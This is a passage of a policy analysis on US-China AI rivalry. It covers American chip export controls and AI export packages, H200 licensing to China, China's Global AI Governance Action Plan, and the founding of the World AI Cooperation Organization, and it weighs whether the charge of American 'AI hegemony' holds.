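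Defenders of the program can answer that nobody has to buy. This is true, and the program's cheap finance may even give a poor country an option it could not otherwise afford. The answer is weaker for hardware, because Washington has some control over the alternatives. It can refuse an Indonesian company a license for Nvidia chips, and it has discouraged the use of Huawei chips.

They can also point out that governments everywhere promote their companies' exports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports $383 billion in foreign deals that companies won with the government's help between January 2025 and October 2026, compared with $73.4 billion in the same part of Biden's term. These are the department's own totals for its general export promotion, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they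 show that the practice is routine under both parties. AI is unusual because the department that promotes American sellers also issues the export licenses. An official who recommends an American package to Jakarta works for the department that can refuse chips to an Indonesian competitor. There is no evidence yet that officials have used this power to force a sale.

The open models that the Action Plan encourages are a better defense against the charge of hegemony, because Washington cannot switch off a copy that another country's government has downloaded. The Action Plan does say that such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. But users would still be free to stop using them, and hegemony in the Chinese sense denies that freedom. This defense does not cover chips, which open models still need to run.

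Some American critics think the program will achieve too little to dominate anybody. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the program as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If they are right about the risk, the program adds little to the dependence that ordinary commerce already creates. But their remedy would bring it closer to what Chinese critics describe, since statecraft means using the sales for political ends.

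The evidence for dependence is therefore mixed. American hardware is hard to switch away from, and Washington has the legal means to exploit that. But the first packages are only weeks old, and the program's effects cannot be judged until customers have bought them.

### Chip controls and pressure on allies

The exclusion argument has more support in the plan. The Action Plan suggests enforcing the chip controls more tightly by using features that verify where a chip is. It also proposes extending the controls on chipmaking machines, which now mostly cover whole machines, to their components. It calls on allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends pressuring them with the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs.

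The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines or software to make a chip for a Chinese customer, Washington can require the factory to get an American license and then refuse it, even if no American company is involved in the sale. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers most of the industry. In 2020 Washington used it to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced chips.

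A secondary tariff punishes one country for its trade with another. In August 2025 Trump put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The same method could mean a tariff on Dutch goods because a Dutch company sold chipmaking machines to China.

Both tools work by threatening allies with losses if they follow their own trade policy, which fits the Chinese meaning of hegemony well. A threat in a strategy paper is still weaker evidence than a tariff. But in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a related threat in a binding rule. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and would consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. The bureau did not demand that these countries adopt controls of their own, as the plan had.

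The main purpose of that rule was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The bureau wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

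The bureau's stated reason is that advanced models can help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. It exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media because they do not pose the same threat. The exemption suggests that Washington is not trying to hold back the whole Chinese internet industry. But the restriction covers every company headquartered in China, whether or not it has military ties, so commercial developers of large models in Beijing feel the effect that Chinese officials complain about.

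### What the United States still sells to China

The controls are partial, and they have loosened as well as tightened. In April 2025, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within American limits. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Global Times accused Washington of "blocking technology" about two weeks after the reversal.

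In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. Officials now judge each license application on its merits, where previously they presumed they would refuse it. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and officials still presume they will refuse shipments to China from third countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

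The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results in November 2026. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and Commerce approved 879,868, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent got approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which makes it harder for the administration to argue that security alone determines who gets chips. The 25% share paid to the Treasury raises the same doubt, because it does not reduce a chip's military usefulness.

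It isn't clear how many of these chips reached China. Nvidia told CNBC that it had since stopped shipping H200s there. Patrick Moorhead, an American industry analyst, thought sales were low because Beijing had not authorized the imports. If so, the Chinese government was keeping out some of the chips that its newspapers blamed Washington for withholding. Cheap access to Nvidia's chips would hurt Huawei, which gives Beijing a reason to block them. Beijing also has a reason to distrust a supplier that changed its policy on the H20 twice within four months.

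American policy in late 2026 was to sell China older chips in limited numbers, refuse it Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and stop Chinese companies from renting the newer chips abroad. This is much less than the "full-chain blockade" that the China News Service described in October, but it is a deliberate attempt to keep a rival behind. It supports the charge of hegemony better than any other American policy in the dispute. Whether the security reasons justify it is a separate question, which the Chinese texts hardly discuss.

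### Is the United States dominant?

American companies have a large lead in chips. The license applications for 3.4 million chips are a rough sign of this, because suppliers expected to sell China millions of H200s and AMD equivalents even though these are no longer their makers' best products. The demand for rented chips in Southeast Asia is another sign, since Chinese companies would have little reason to train models in Thai or Malaysian data centers if they could get enough good chips at home.

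America's lead in models was smaller. The strongest public models in late 2026 were American, but Chinese developers were only months behind, and they made the best models that anyone could download. Even some American start-ups relied on them. A government that wanted a capable model outside American control could have downloaded a Chinese one for free.

"AI hegemony" therefore describes American power too broadly. Washington cannot decide who has access to a good model, but it has far more say over who gets large numbers of advanced chips. A country that downloads a Chinese model will probably still run it on American hardware.

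## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan as the contrasting message

When Global Times accused Washington of AI hegemony, it offered the proposals from the Shanghai conference as the alternative. The main one was the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025, which has a preamble and 13 numbered paragraphs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text on its website.

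### What the plan asks for

The preamble lists six principles: using AI for good and in the service of people, respecting national sovereignty, serving development goals, keeping AI safe and controllable, promoting fairness and inclusiveness, and cooperating openly. The 13 actions overlap a good deal.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks and data centers, and for a unified standard for computing power. It supports cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation, and an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". It also calls for data to move freely within the law, possibly through a global sharing platform. It supports a role for established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union in technical standards. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing threat information. It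 encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. The plan calls for the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governance and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Most of the remaining actions concern using AI in industry and public services and limiting its energy and water use.

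Some of this language commits governments to little. Each government can decide which technology is "sensitive", so Washington could accept the sentence about open flows and keep restricting advanced chips. The condition that data flows be "lawful" and "orderly" likewise allows China's own limits on sending data abroad.

Neither the English nor the Chinese version of the plan uses the word hegemony (霸权) or names the United States (美国). The nearest thing to a complaint is a call in the second action to "reduce and remove technology barriers". This is milder than the 2023 Initiative, in which China opposed exclusive groups and unilateral coercion. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes China's vision as one that "opposes U.S. hegemony", but this is an interpretation, and the explicit accusation came from the newspapers.

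The conference issued the plan, not the Chinese government directly. Liu's China Daily opinion piece *A new paradigm* (2025) calls it "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the plan names no partners and has no signatories. It is best read as a statement of Chinese policy, since China hosted the conference and Premier Li Qiang announced the plan there (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The plan has no legal force and sets no deadlines or budget. It is separate from the State Council's "AI Plus" directive of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI inside China, although it uses the same slogan.

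### Li Qiang's speech and the three-day gap

In his opening speech, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). Reuters reported that he also warned, without naming the United States, against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in the Indian magazine Outlook Business.

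Chinese officials had almost certainly drafted their plan before they saw the American one, and the three-day gap looks like a coincidence. Trump's order of January 2025 gave his officials 180 days to write a plan, which made it due around 22 July, and the Shanghai conference usually meets in July. The Chinese plan also does not address specific proposals in the American one, such as the export packages or the alliance. It builds on the 2023 Initiative and on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

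China was still responding to Washington in a looser sense. Just Security argues that Beijing's image as a champion of multilateralism took shape in direct opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance. The chip controls date from 2022, which gave Chinese officials almost three years to work out a response.

### The two plans compared

| | America's AI Action Plan | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
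|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American "global dominance" in AI | AI as an "international public good" |
| Partners | Countries willing to join an American AI alliance | All countries, with special attention to the Global South |
| Open models | Encourages them, and hopes American ones become global standards | Encourages shared open-source platforms and documentation |
| Standards | Counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Work through international bodies and dialogue between national ones |
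| Safety | Names types of risk and the agencies that will test for them | Asks for risk assessment and testing, but assigns them to nobody |
| Enforcement | Export controls, with possible tariffs on allies that undercut them | None |

The difference over partners matters most to the charge of hegemony. Washington intends to favor buyers who join its alliance and align their export controls with its own. China's plan has no such condition, and a government could follow all 13 actions while buying only American chips. A year later, the State Department's draft letter telling governments to choose sides sharpened this contrast.

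The two governments also differ over the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI governance. China supported the new UN bodies, so it can fairly claim to be more multilateral than the United States on this point.

The contrast over enforcement is less meaningful because the two plans are different kinds of document. The White House plan sets out work for US agencies, while the plan published at the Shanghai conference is an appeal to the world that asks so little that it hardly needs penalties. China's own trade controls and industrial policy would be a fairer comparison with the American plan.

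The American plan is more useful than the Chinese one on safety, even though the Trump administration dislikes the term "AI safety". It directs named bodies in the Commerce Department to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Just Security judges that both governments still put safety well behind economic growth. Chinese leaders have since said more about safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the need to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She doubts that he means quite the same thing by "loss of control" as Western safety researchers do.

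### China's own AI exports

Just Security's main argument is that the American and Chinese approaches are more alike than the rhetoric suggests. Both governments want AI adopted quickly at home, both promote exports and open models to win foreign markets, and both want to shape international standards. Openness also helps China commercially, because its companies make cheap models that need less computing power, and giving them away is a fast way to win users abroad.

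The text of the plan supports this reading. Its proposals for helping developing countries include joint infrastructure projects and "supply-demand matchmaking events" for the AI industry. China is one of the few countries with much to supply, so Chinese companies would make a large share of the sales. This approach clearly resembles the American program, in which diplomats offer packages from a menu. Chinese officials call their version capacity building, and it may well be that too, since a country that gets a data center and trained engineers is better off no matter who profits from the sale.

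Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China goes further, describing the new organization in DigiChina's forum as "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack." She sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to make other countries dependent. Chinese writers make the same argument against Washington, and open models weaken it in both cases. But a user who can keep a downloaded model still depends on the developer for the next version. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to do so.

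Standards can create dependence without anyone making a threat. Suppose a ministry in Zambia writes a tender for a data center and requires equipment that meets a standard designed around Huawei's chips. Huawei can bid at once, while its competitors have to adapt their products first. After the first purchase, compatibility becomes a reason to buy from Huawei again. This can happen even if the standard is technically good, so it matters a great deal who writes it. The plan's call for a unified computing standard doesn't prove that China intends to create such dependence, especially as the plan also proposes working through international bodies where other countries have a voice.

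The political vetting of Chinese models is a more direct problem for a plan that promises to protect the diversity of human civilization. As Just Security points out, the Chinese authorities vet models for agreement with "core socialist values" before release, and models have to refuse questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but developers train some of the refusals into the models, so users abroad who download them get the refusals too. Most users will not remove them, though someone with the skill and computing power can, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025.

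Just Security likens China's rules for chatbots to the White House's plan to use federal purchasing to police "ideological bias" in models. Both are attempts to influence what models say, but the Chinese rules are much stricter. A Chinese company must follow them to legally offer its chatbot to the public at home, while an American company that ignores the White House's preferences may lose a government customer.

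Chinese officials and newspapers have mostly defended the plan and the new organization in general terms rather than answering these criticisms. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Global AI governance depends on action"), a November article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argued that governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. Under-representation is a good reason for a new organization, but its members could still end up dependent on Chinese suppliers. On vetting, Chinese officials could reply that national sovereignty allows each country to set the rules for its own market. That would justify China's rules within China, but it would give the user in Nairobi no reason to accept them.

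In his 2026 speech, Xi said that AI should not erode the cultures of different countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, applies that principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to rely less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

### The 2026 conference and the new organization

Li's proposal became a treaty almost a year later, on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

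WAICO is outside the UN, although the plan calls the UN the main channel. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Supporting the UN is nevertheless one of WAICO's three stated priorities, and in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres welcomes it as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. WAICO can operate outside the UN and support it for now, but these roles could conflict if WAICO began to write rules that UN bodies were also negotiating.

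SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the other two priorities as capacity building, including training, and matching suppliers of AI with buyers. A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards among the organization's main functions. SESEC considers it an open question whether the result will be real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

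Xi opened the conference the next day, his first in-person appearance there (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. The target was obvious, but the word "hegemony" does not appear in the published text (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The commerce ministry used the word ten days later.

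He also pledged that over the following five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars, enable 30 countries to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and set up AI application centers with six regional and other groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training pledge is modest, amounting to fewer than eight places a year per country if spread over about 130 developing countries. The weather system could be more useful to a country with frequent floods and few forecasters.

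Chinese ministries added further documents at the conference. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) says the planning agency and other departments issued a cooperation plan with measures on areas including data, computing power and open source. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that another plan, on AI ethics, was released under the guidance of the industry ministry. Like the 2025 plan, these documents are better evidence of intentions than of results.

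Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, making China the first to ratify it. Xinhua reported that the spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still talking about getting the organization into operation, so WAICO itself had probably delivered no projects by then.

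SESEC's list of the first 37 members has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, or about 3.3 billion people, of whom more than 1.4 billion are Chinese.

Developing countries have responded unevenly. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Pakistan joined WAICO, so its membership extends well beyond Washington's adversaries. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the conference that it could become a leading institution in global AI, although Xinhua, which quoted him, had an incentive to select praise. India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and all European Union members are absent from SESEC's list. Schaefer thought China's offer more attractive than its earlier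 attempts to found technology bodies, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she believed in its success.

A government can sign without accepting the Chinese view of American hegemony. Joining appears to require little of a government, and it brings a chance of training, equipment and a vote in the council. Costigan thinks China's promise to protect countries from exclusion appeals to governments without leading AI companies of their own, which is most governments. Washington may have strengthened that appeal with its November license rule for advanced chips, since three of the five countries the rule singled out, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO. The other two, Singapore and Thailand, are not on SESEC's list, so the rule was probably not a punishment for joining.
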